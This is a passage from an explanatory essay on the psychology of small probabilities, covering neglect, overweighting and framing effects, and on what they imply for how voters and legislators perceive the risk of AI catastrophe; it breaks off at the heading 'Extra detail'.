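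The answers were also not very coherent. At least once, about 46% of the 982 respondents offered to pay more to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one. People who worried about flooding or expected to regret being uninsured tended to have lower thresholds, but these two feelings explained only about 2% of the variation in thresholds. Education made no detectable difference.

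Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, found less support for a threshold. They had 96 students earn money and then insure it against a 1% or 0.5% chance of loss, and concluded that most had no specific threshold probability. But because even the smaller risk is 50 times as large as 1 in 10,000, many students could have had thresholds too low for the experiment to detect.

Half of the students had to name a price for the insurance. To protect all their money, they offered an average of 136 units of experimental currency against the 1% risk and 131 against the 0.5% risk. Halving the probability made almost no difference to the average offer, and both averages were more than 25 times the expected loss. Individual offers varied so widely that these averages, too, probably describe few of the students.

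Whether people treat a small probability as zero may depend less on its size than on the effort of finding it out. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) propose that people would make sensible decisions if they knew the true probability of a rare event, but that discovering it takes effort. Someone who suspects that a risk is negligible may never start looking. One of their later experiments, reported in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, fits this idea. They told people the probability and cost of a hurricane before a series of insurance decisions, and 63% behaved consistently with the standard economic theory of choice.

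The probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to look up than that of a hurricane. A voter who tries will find experts who disagree by several orders of magnitude, and may reasonably doubt that the search was worth the effort. If Kunreuther and Pauly are right, many people will dismiss the risk without having formed any view of its size. When these people tell a pollster that a catastrophe is "not at all likely", their answer may indicate only that they have never looked into it.

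### Learning from experience

Whether people ignore a risk also depends on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues illustrate this with a childhood vaccine in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Parents who look up the side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure follow. The parents may therefore worry about a side effect that the doctor hardly considers.

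To test this idea, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options, for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and had to learn about the outcomes by clicking. Each click showed one random outcome, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing the button that would determine their payment.

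In one choice, which resembled a small-scale disaster, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about them by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who clicked acted as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, and those who read the odds acted as if it were more likely.

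The students who clicked made a median of only 15 clicks across the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent clicks also had more influence. The results of a student's later clicks predicted 75% of choices, while the results of earlier clicks predicted 59%. A rare event usually hasn't happened recently, so people who rely on recent experience will tend to discount it even if they have seen it before.

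People who see only a small sample are more likely to underestimate the chance of a rare outcome than to overestimate it, even when the draws are fair and everyone reports honestly what they saw. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance. On average they will see it twice, but according to Hertwig and colleagues, 392 of them will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more.

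Later researchers found a smaller difference between reading and clicking. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it grew in those choices as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap nearly vanished on one measure and shrank considerably on the other. Decisions about AI rarely include a sure thing, because slowing its development also has uncertain consequences, so the 20-point figure may be a poor guide to them.

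The largest cause of the gap was that people looked at too few outcomes. They made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Fox and Hadar had already argued in 2006 that unrepresentative samples could explain the gap, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). On this view, people may weigh the outcomes they have seen sensibly but have seen too few of them.

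Researchers disagree about whether anything else is involved. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which people's experience closely matched the true odds, and still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, suggest the gap also arises because a frequency observed in a sample justifies less confidence than a stated probability. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap ran the other way once they controlled for biases in sampling. This dispute matters less for AI catastrophe than for gambles, because nobody has experienced such a catastrophe.

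Most people get descriptions of AI catastrophe from warnings and experience with AI from everyday use. In a demonstration described by the psychologist Ido Erev, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first most preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback, they had switched to the gamble. People could similarly come to discount warnings about AI as they use chatbots daily without disaster.

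But that was a game with a 5% risk and quick feedback, and most researchers in this field call an event rare if its probability is 20% or less. The polls also suggest other influences. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, although no such catastrophe happened.

### How much a clean record proves

If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in each period, about 90% of people who watch for 100 periods will never see it happen (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90).

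| Risk in each period | No event in 10 periods | No event in 100 periods | No event in 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an observer would need to watch for about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT has been available for only four years. If the risk of AI catastrophe were 1 in 2,400 a year, roughly what the Metaculus forecast implies when spread evenly to 2100, the chance of four years without one would be 99.8%. Even if the risk were 5% a year, the chance would be 81%. People who feel reassured because nothing has happened yet would probably have seen the same record even at that higher risk.

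A short record without a catastrophe is still some evidence against high estimates of the risk, but it barely helps distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. A legislator might think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 35% chance if the higher figure were right and a 99% chance if the lower one were, so after ten such years the legislator should reduce the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 26%. If the choice were instead between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the same ten years would reduce the probability of the higher figure by only a quarter of a percentage point.

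These calculations assume that the risk stays the same. In the experiments, each button kept its odds however often the student clicked. But AI systems change from year to year, and so do the precautions around them and the tasks they are given. If the danger comes mainly from systems more capable than any yet built, the years since 2022 resemble clicks on a different button, and the lack of a catastrophe in those years is weak evidence about later systems.

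This argument can be taken too far. If someone dismisses every uneventful year because the next system will be different, no amount of good news can lower their estimate. If they predicted that a particular generation of systems would cause a catastrophe and it didn't, they should become less confident in the reasoning behind that prediction.

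## When do people give a small probability too much weight?

Many people in the insurance experiments paid far too much for protection against a 1% risk, rather than rounding it to zero. This is overweighting, which means acting as if a small probability were larger than stated. The best-known description of overweighting comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

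In the standard economic theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, they multiply it by a "decision weight" instead. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for the weight w of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, every weight equals its probability. As γ falls below 1, small probabilities get more weight and large ones get less. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69.

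For a 1% risk, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417. Adding 0.99^0.69 gives 1.0348, and raising that sum to the power of 1/0.69 gives the bottom of the fraction, 1.051. The weight is 0.0417 / 1.051, or about 4%.

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |
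| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in a million | 72 in a million | 72 |

When p is tiny, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is close to p^0.69. Making a risk ten times smaller therefore reduces its weight only about fivefold. Someone who followed this curve would take small risks too seriously and pay too little attention to the differences between them. If new evidence cut their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the weight would fall by a factor of 116 instead of 1,000.

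The curve is also steep near zero. Eliminating a 0.1% risk reduces its weight by 0.84 percentage points, about 13 times as much as reducing a risk from 50% to 49.9%. A politician who promises to eliminate a small risk may therefore win more support than one who promises an equal reduction in a large risk.

### Where the curve runs out of data

The estimate of 0.69 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed them a gamble next to a list of certain gains or losses, and their choices revealed which certain amount they considered equivalent to the gamble. The lowest probability in the gambles was 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits reasonably well only between 5% and 95%.

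Only two of the gambles involved a 1% chance of a loss. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14. The expected losses were $2 and $4. Combining the weighting curve with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of how bad losses feel gives about $5 and $10, too high for the first gamble and too low for the second. So the curve is already unreliable at 1%, a probability 10,000 times larger than one in a million.

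The lower rows of the table are therefore extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman warned that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", which resembles the split in the insurance experiments. Even among their 25 students, three usually preferred to gamble when a loss was unlikely, while the others usually preferred to avoid the risk.

### Overestimating and overweighting

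Overweighting a risk is different from overestimating it. A juror who hears that a system has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster overestimates the risk if she thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, and overweights it if she accepts the figure but treats the developer as if the risk were 72 in a million. The same person can do both. If the true risk is 0.1% and someone believes it is 1%, the curve gives their belief a weight of 4%, or 40 times the true probability.

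People overestimate small probabilities when they have to work them out. In *Expectation Formation in an Evolving Game of Uncertainty*, Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) had people bet on one car in a simulated race without knowing the odds. During the race, participants estimated how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from that point, and the researchers found the true figure by simulation. People tended to overestimate low chances and underestimate high ones, and practice over six races helped only a little. Those who were less sure of their estimates also responded less to real changes in the odds.

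It is hard to show that a voter has overestimated the risk of AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure the true risk through repeated trials. Overweighting is easier to test, because a researcher can state a probability and see how people act on it. But the researcher must separate the weight people give to the probability from how much they care about the outcome. A 1-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so someone who would spend a lot to prevent it may not be overweighting the probability. The researcher could check by varying the probability, keeping the outcome the same, and seeing whether the amount people will pay changes in proportion.

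### Strong feelings

In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee proposed that people weigh probabilities differently when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked students what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance was 99%, the median offer was $18 to avoid the cash loss and $10 to avoid the shock. When it was 1%, the median offer was $1 for the cash loss but $7 for the shock. Cutting the chance from 99% to 1% lowered the median offer for the shock by only 30%. One explanation is that people imagine the shock, and it is just as unpleasant to imagine at 1% as at 99%.

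The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to law and policy in 2002. He called it "probability neglect", which means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students facing a risk ten times as large offered more, but not nearly ten times as much. A vivid description of the cancer also raised the offers. Sunstein worried that governments would respond to public alarm by spending too much on frightening but unlikely hazards.

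Probability neglect could also cause people to underreact. A voter who is equally alarmed by a 1-in-a-million risk and a 1-in-100 risk will want too much done about the first or too little about the second. If new evidence shows that a risk is far larger than experts had thought, this voter won't become more concerned.

Later studies give the emotional explanation mixed support. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, tried this one with several thousand people and did not find the reversal. It didn't repeat the electric shock experiment.

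The shock result also has an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that people find it easy to combine a probability with a sum of money, because both are numbers. One percent of $20 is 20 cents, but the value of 1% of an electric shock is much less obvious. Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz reported in 2014 that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects than between equivalent sums of money. That finding fits the emotional explanation, but it also fits the numerical one, because side effects aren't numbers either.

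Which explanation is right may not matter much for AI catastrophe. Human extinction is frightening and hard to put a price on, so either explanation suggests that people's reactions will depend only weakly on its probability. The insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, in which worry mattered more than probability, is consistent with this.

### Doubt about one's own answer

People may also overweight a small probability because they aren't sure how to respond to it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to put a value on a gamble, and then how certain they were that its true value to them was within a dollar or so of their answer. They asked similar questions about other tasks, in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In more than 80% of decisions about gambles, people expressed some doubt.

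People who were less certain of their answers responded less to the stated probabilities. When people were completely certain, the median answer showed essentially no overweighting or underweighting. Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder, for instance by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or adding another stage to the gamble. People then became less certain, and their answers departed further from the stated probabilities.

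Enke and Graeber suggest that people who can't work out a precise answer start from some middling default and adjust it too little. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to the stated probability and 10% to a default of 50%. They would treat a 1% risk as 5.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%), a 0.1% risk as 5.1%, and a 1-in-a-million risk as 5.0%. Even a slight pull towards the middle would erase nearly all the difference between a small risk and a tiny one. This person would treat a 1-in-a-million risk as about 50,000 times larger than it is, which is a much larger distortion than Tversky and Kahneman's curve produces.

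In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column for general readers, Enke and Graeber give an example from April 2011. Intelligence officers told President Obama that there was a 30% to 95% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama replied, "This is 50:50." A voter who hears that experts put the risk of AI catastrophe anywhere from below 0.01% to above 99% may also treat it as about 50:50. That would help explain why some pollsters get such high answers, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly for AI.

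Enke and Graeber found the same pull towards the middle when people estimated probabilities themselves. Overestimating and overweighting may therefore have a common cause, even though they are different errors.

However, a pull towards the middle doesn't always make rare events seem more likely. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues told people that a computer would bid at random in an auction, with every number from 1 to 100 equally likely. They asked how likely the bid was to fall in each fifth of that range. The correct answer was 20% for each, but in the basic version of the experiment people gave an average of 30% to the middle fifth and 12% to each of the lowest and highest fifths.

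A pull towards the middle of the scale could therefore raise or lower people's estimates of AI catastrophe, depending on how a pollster asks. If people give a single percentage, the middle is 50%, so the pull raises small estimates. If they divide 100 points among outcomes ranging from very good to catastrophic, the middle is a moderate outcome, so the pull could take points away from catastrophe.

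### Does overweighting have anything to do with risk?

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the usual pattern would appear without risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty. In the "lottery" version, participants received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which was $2.50 for certain. Other sets contained losses instead of gains.

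A person who enjoys or dislikes risk may reasonably value the lottery at more or less than $2.50, but the mirror is worth exactly $2.50 to anyone. Yet people overvalued the mirror about as much as the lottery. Across eight pairs of lotteries and mirrors with probabilities from 10% to 90%, the pattern that economists usually attribute to probability weighting was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. People who showed it strongly with lotteries also tended to show it strongly with mirrors. Oprea concluded that the pattern is largely a mistake people make when something is hard to value, and that it reveals little about their attitudes to risk.

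Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a critique in 2025, which Simonsohn summarised on the research blog Data Colada. They argued that the experiment had confused participants. About 75% got at least one comprehension question wrong, and some probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Participants also gave incoherent valuations in 21% of cases, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance. Among the 25% who made no comprehension errors, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and showed the usual pattern only for the lotteries.

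A researcher could easily mistake careless answers for probability weighting. Suppose 80 out of 100 people correctly value the mirror with ten full boxes at $2.50, and the other 20 pick a number between $0 and $25 at random, averaging $12.50. The group's average is then $4.50, or 18% of $25, which is close to the 17% weight that Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives a 10% probability.

This problem is much worse for tiny probabilities. Suppose 99 out of 100 people would pay nothing to avoid a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $25, and the other person picks a price up to $25 at random. The average offer would be about 12.5 cents, or 5,000 times the expected loss, even though nobody had thought about the probability.

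In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates fell sharply as they got feedback. Oprea also objected to the use of medians. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the usual direction, as were about three quarters of individual errors. The correlation between people's errors on mirrors and lotteries also remained.

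*“Complexity” 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) returns to the argument about medians and notes that an average is especially sensitive to careless answers, because someone who should say $2.50 can err much further above that figure than below it. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) adds that careless answers could also produce the correlation, since the same people would be careless in both tasks.

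One way to reduce the problem is to offer a simple choice, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25. People who choose at random split evenly, so they can't create a majority for the gamble. Results from such choices also conflict. According to Data Colada, Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, though only half of the participants chose the 10% gamble. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

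Both sides agree that careless answers can look like probability weighting, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this. The critique casts serious doubt on the claim that risk has almost nothing to do with the pattern, because the people who best understood the tasks were the most likely to treat those with and without risk differently. But some of those people still made the usual errors when there was no risk, so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains part of the pattern. None of this evidence is about tiny probabilities, since the lowest probability in Oprea's experiment was 10%.

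### Mistake or preference?

If overweighting is a mistake, people would presumably want to avoid it, and presenting the risk more clearly might help them. But there may be nothing to correct if it is a preference, since someone might understand exactly what a 1-in-1,000 risk is and still be willing to pay a lot for the peace of mind of removing it. A legislator who regards overweighting as a preference would have more reason to follow the public's wishes as they are, rather than wanting to inform the public first, as a legislator who considers it a mistake would.

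Researchers have identified mistakes by looking for doubt about one's own decision, as Enke and Graeber did, or for similar behaviour in a task without risk, as in Oprea's mirrors. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of evidence in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The experiments covered other well-known patterns in risky choice, such as people's reluctance to accept small gambles even at favourable odds, but not the overweighting of small probabilities.

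Comparing risky and riskless tasks suggested that people who avoided small gambles were making a mistake, but the doubt measure suggested that the mistake was accepting them. When Bernheim and colleagues prominently reminded people that the riskless tasks involved no risk, people made far fewer errors that resembled risk aversion. Much of the similarity between the risky and riskless tasks had apparently come from people confusing them.

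Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they had doubts about their risky choices. In half the cases, the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive. This might mean they were worried about an unlucky result rather than about having chosen badly.

Enke and Graeber (2026) saw the paper before its release and tested this interpretation with another 206 people. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, they report that when asked to clarify, about three quarters of those who gave this reason said that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which option was best. They suggest that patterns like overweighting may be reasonable responses to imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. A juror may understand that a risk is 1 in 10,000 and still not know whether a careful company would accept it. That juror may need help interpreting the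 number, such as a comparison with risks that careful companies do accept.

The evidence that difficulty increases overweighting is stronger than the evidence that clarity reduces it. When Enke and Graeber made problems harder, overweighting increased. Oprea tried to make the arithmetic easier by using four boxes instead of 100, but overweighting persisted. However, four boxes can't represent a chance smaller than one in four, so this result is little help in deciding how best to present a chance of one in a million.

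In a short *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that the experiment rejects prospect theory, and says the theory has always been a description of what people do. A campaigner could therefore use it to predict how voters will respond to a small risk without judging whether their response is a mistake.

### When the same person ignores and overweights a risk

Tversky and Kahneman's students had to consider a 1% risk because it was on the screen. Outside a laboratory, people have to notice a risk before they give it any weight. As with flood insurance, just asking about a risk probably makes people less likely to ignore it and more likely to overweight it.

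Vividness may also lead people to give a small probability too much weight, because a frightening image can draw attention to a risk and make its probability seem less important. People tend to overweight a small probability when they read the odds and underweight it when they learn about the risk from experience.

Doubt could lead people to give a small probability too much weight or too little, depending on where they start. Enke and Graeber assume that people start somewhere in the middle, such as 50:50, so doubt makes small probabilities seem larger. But someone who starts from the fact that the world has never ended might adjust too little from zero, and doubt would then lead them to dismiss the risk. Too much weight seems more likely once a researcher has asked about a risk, because ambiguity made people in Schade and colleagues' experiment more willing to pay for protection.

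A voter could therefore ignore the risk of AI catastrophe for months and then demand drastic action after seeing a frightening documentary. Their support for regulation could rise and fall without any change in the evidence. A pollster could look for this by first asking people which dangers the government should spend more on, without offering a list, and only then asking about AI. If few people mention AI at first but many then call it an urgent threat, their concern has little influence on them until someone brings it up.

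## Why does the same risk seem larger or smaller when it is described differently?

Anyone who describes a small risk has to choose a number format, a time period and a level of detail. In the extinction survey, changing the method changed people's own estimates. When people are given a number instead, two descriptions of the same risk can still leave them with different impressions of its size.

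### Number formats

Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death, using death rates that other people had guessed. Participants rated each cause twice, a week apart, once with deaths given per 100 people and once with deaths given per 10,000. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, report that participants rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

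People in this experiment seem to have focused on the number of deaths and paid too little attention to the size of the group. Psychologists call this ratio bias. But Yamagishi stated the group size only once, at the start of each session, so some participants may have lost track of it. The bias may be weaker in a news story that gives both numbers in the same sentence.

Professionals also react to the format of a number. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about patients who might become violent after leaving hospital. In one comparison, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a patient with a 20% chance of becoming violent, but 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients become violent. Slovic and colleagues suggest that "20 out of 100" brings to mind frightening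 images of violent patients, while "20%" does not. Clinicians who had to estimate the risk themselves, though, gave lower estimates as frequencies than as probabilities.

A risk can seem either larger or smaller when it is given as a frequency instead of a percentage. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies, but only in three of four scenarios, and the difference seemed to grow with the probability. *Maximizers’ Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* found the opposite, with average risk ratings of 3.26 for percentages and 2.66 for frequencies. It is also unclear what readers would picture if the risk of an AI catastrophe were given as a frequency. A clinician can imagine 20 out of 100 patients, but there is only one world, so "1 out of 10,000 worlds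 like ours" may sound more like science fiction than a warning.

### The 1-in-X effect

A numerator of 1 seems to make a risk look larger. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, asked 63 patients in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 200 and others that it was 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the second at 3.1. The first group was also more worried.

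Ratio bias would predict the reverse, because 5 is larger than 1. Pighin and colleagues found the same 1-in-X effect when they compared 1 in 12 with 10 in 120, but no clear difference between 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, where neither numerator is 1. Researchers still can't say exactly when ratio bias will outweigh the 1-in-X effect.

Describing a risk as 1-in-X appears to make it seem larger, but the effect is modest. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the original experiment five times and found no statistically significant difference in three of those attempts. When they combined their results with the original ones, covering 1,131 people, the average difference was 0.42 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who reads the 1-in-X version will rate the risk higher than a random person who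 reads the other version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) tested several formats on 3,207 people and found that 1-in-X did not consistently raise perceived risk.

One possible explanation is that a single case is easier to bring to mind than several. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) reports ten experiments that favoured this explanation over the idea that people feel more empathy for one victim.

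It is less clear whether the format changes what people do. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, studied 1,318 people and found that the format affected how likely an illness seemed, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to accept treatment. The 1-in-X format made severe and mild illnesses seem more likely by about the same amount. People also judged severe illnesses to be more likely than mild ones, so a severe illness in the 1-in-X format seemed the most likely of all. An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe, which suggests that the 1-in-X format would make it seem even more likely.

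The effect on choices was clearer when real money was at stake. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023), people received £1 and could either give up 5 pence for certain or take a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people gambled when the chance was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The difference remained when the certain loss was 6 pence but disappeared at 7 pence, when the gamble was clearly the better deal. If the same holds in politics, the format may influence voters who are undecided about a policy but make little difference to those with a firm view.

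Most of these probabilities are far larger than one in a million. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100" than for percentages, 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". The lowest risk tested was 0.1%, where the differences seemed to be shrinking. But Pighin and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to holiday in a country where 1 in 3,811 people had COVID-19 than in one where 26 in 100,000 had it, which is the same rate. So the effect may persist down to about 0.03%, and nobody seems to know what happens at 1 in 30 million.

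### "Double the risk"

A relative risk is the ratio of two probabilities, so it doesn't show how large either one is. The headline "New AI system doubles the risk of catastrophe" would be true whether the risk rose from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 5% to 10%, although the second increase is 50,000 times as large.

Relative risks can be very persuasive, even to doctors. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked general practitioners to imagine that they were 55-year-old women deciding whether to take a drug. 68% would take it to halve their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, but only 18% would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. An AI safety law could similarly be described as raising humanity's chance of survival from 99.9998% to 99.9999%, and few voters would find that persuasive.

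In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested the two formats on a real news story. In March 2019, readers of the BBC's website saw one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. The relative version said eating more than two portions a week lowered the risk by 50%. The absolute version said about 9 in 100 people who ate that many mushrooms developed the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion a week.

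In the survey that followed, 189 readers of the relative version guessed the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 9 and 17 in 100, close to the true values, but individual guesses were off by a median of 6 and 11 percentage points. The typical reader of the absolute version remembered both numbers exactly. Readers also found the absolute version just as interesting and easy to understand as the relative one.

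The readers' guesses probably averaged out well because most people have some idea of how common memory problems are in old age. They have no similar experience for judging how likely an AI catastrophe was before a new system "doubled" the risk. Someone who started from the extinction survey's first median would imagine an increase from 2% to 4%, while someone who started from the second would imagine one from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million.

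Relative risks do help when experts disagree about the absolute ones. Suppose one expert puts the risk of human extinction from an AI system at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%, but both think that a safety test would halve it. A legislator could conclude that this test is better than one that both experts think would cut the risk by a tenth. But the legislator couldn't tell how much the test is worth. In a world of 8 billion people, it would prevent 4,000 expected deaths if the first expert is right and 400 million if the second is.

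### One trip or a lifetime

In the 1970s, few American drivers wore seat belts, even though most knew that belts prevented injuries. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. Only about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and each safe trip without a belt reinforced the habit of not wearing one. But at about 800 trips a year, an average American would make 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 1 in 3.

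Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those given the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those given the lifetime figures expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

However, those who saw the lifetime figures also read that seat belts were "quite important", while the others read that they were "just not necessary". These statements could have caused much of the difference in their answers. Slovic and colleagues also asked people what they expected to do, but didn't check whether anyone wore a belt afterwards.

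Studies of flood risk support the idea that a risk seems larger when it is stated over a longer period. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found that people perceived more danger when they read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people's choices had real financial consequences. Stating the risk over a longer period still had an effect when people could learn from experience, even though experience often leads people to discount rare events.

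Much of the effect of describing a risk over a longer period comes from the larger number, so a longer period may not help if the number stays small. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describing a 1% yearly flood risk as 10% over a decade could help, but 1% over a decade might not be enough for a 0.1% yearly risk. The summary suggests telling people that they face an 18% chance of at least one flood in 200 years. That figure is correct, but the period is far longer than a homeowner's lifetime. Chaudhry and colleagues also found that very long periods make people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

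The choice of period can also make the risk from AI look much larger or smaller. The Metaculus forecast of roughly 1 in 2,400 a year comes to about 1 in 900,000 a day. A technology company could truthfully tell customers that today's risk is lower than 1 in 800,000. Research on seat belts suggests that people would find this reassuring, even though they face the risk again every day.

People can also express a yearly probability as a waiting time, as in "100-year flood". *The Effects of “Time” and “Probability” Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026) found that waiting times made a risk seem smaller than yearly probabilities did when the probability was extremely low, but larger when it was moderately low. A "once in 2,400 years" catastrophe would therefore probably seem less urgent than one with a 1-in-2,400 chance each year. The phrase also suggests that the catastrophe is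 about 2,400 years away, even though it would be equally likely every year.

Stating a risk over a longer period sometimes makes it seem larger, even though the rate hasn't changed. Bonner and Newell asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death from daily or yearly death tolls, such as 100 cancer deaths a day and 36,500 a year. On a scale from 0 to 25, the average rating was 13.2 for daily tolls and 14.5 for yearly ones. The students seem to have responded to the larger number, much as Yamagishi's participants did. An earlier study found that "every day" sounded more threatening than "every year", but it described the toll only as "a significant number" of people, so readers may have needed the period to guess how many that was.

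### Extra detail

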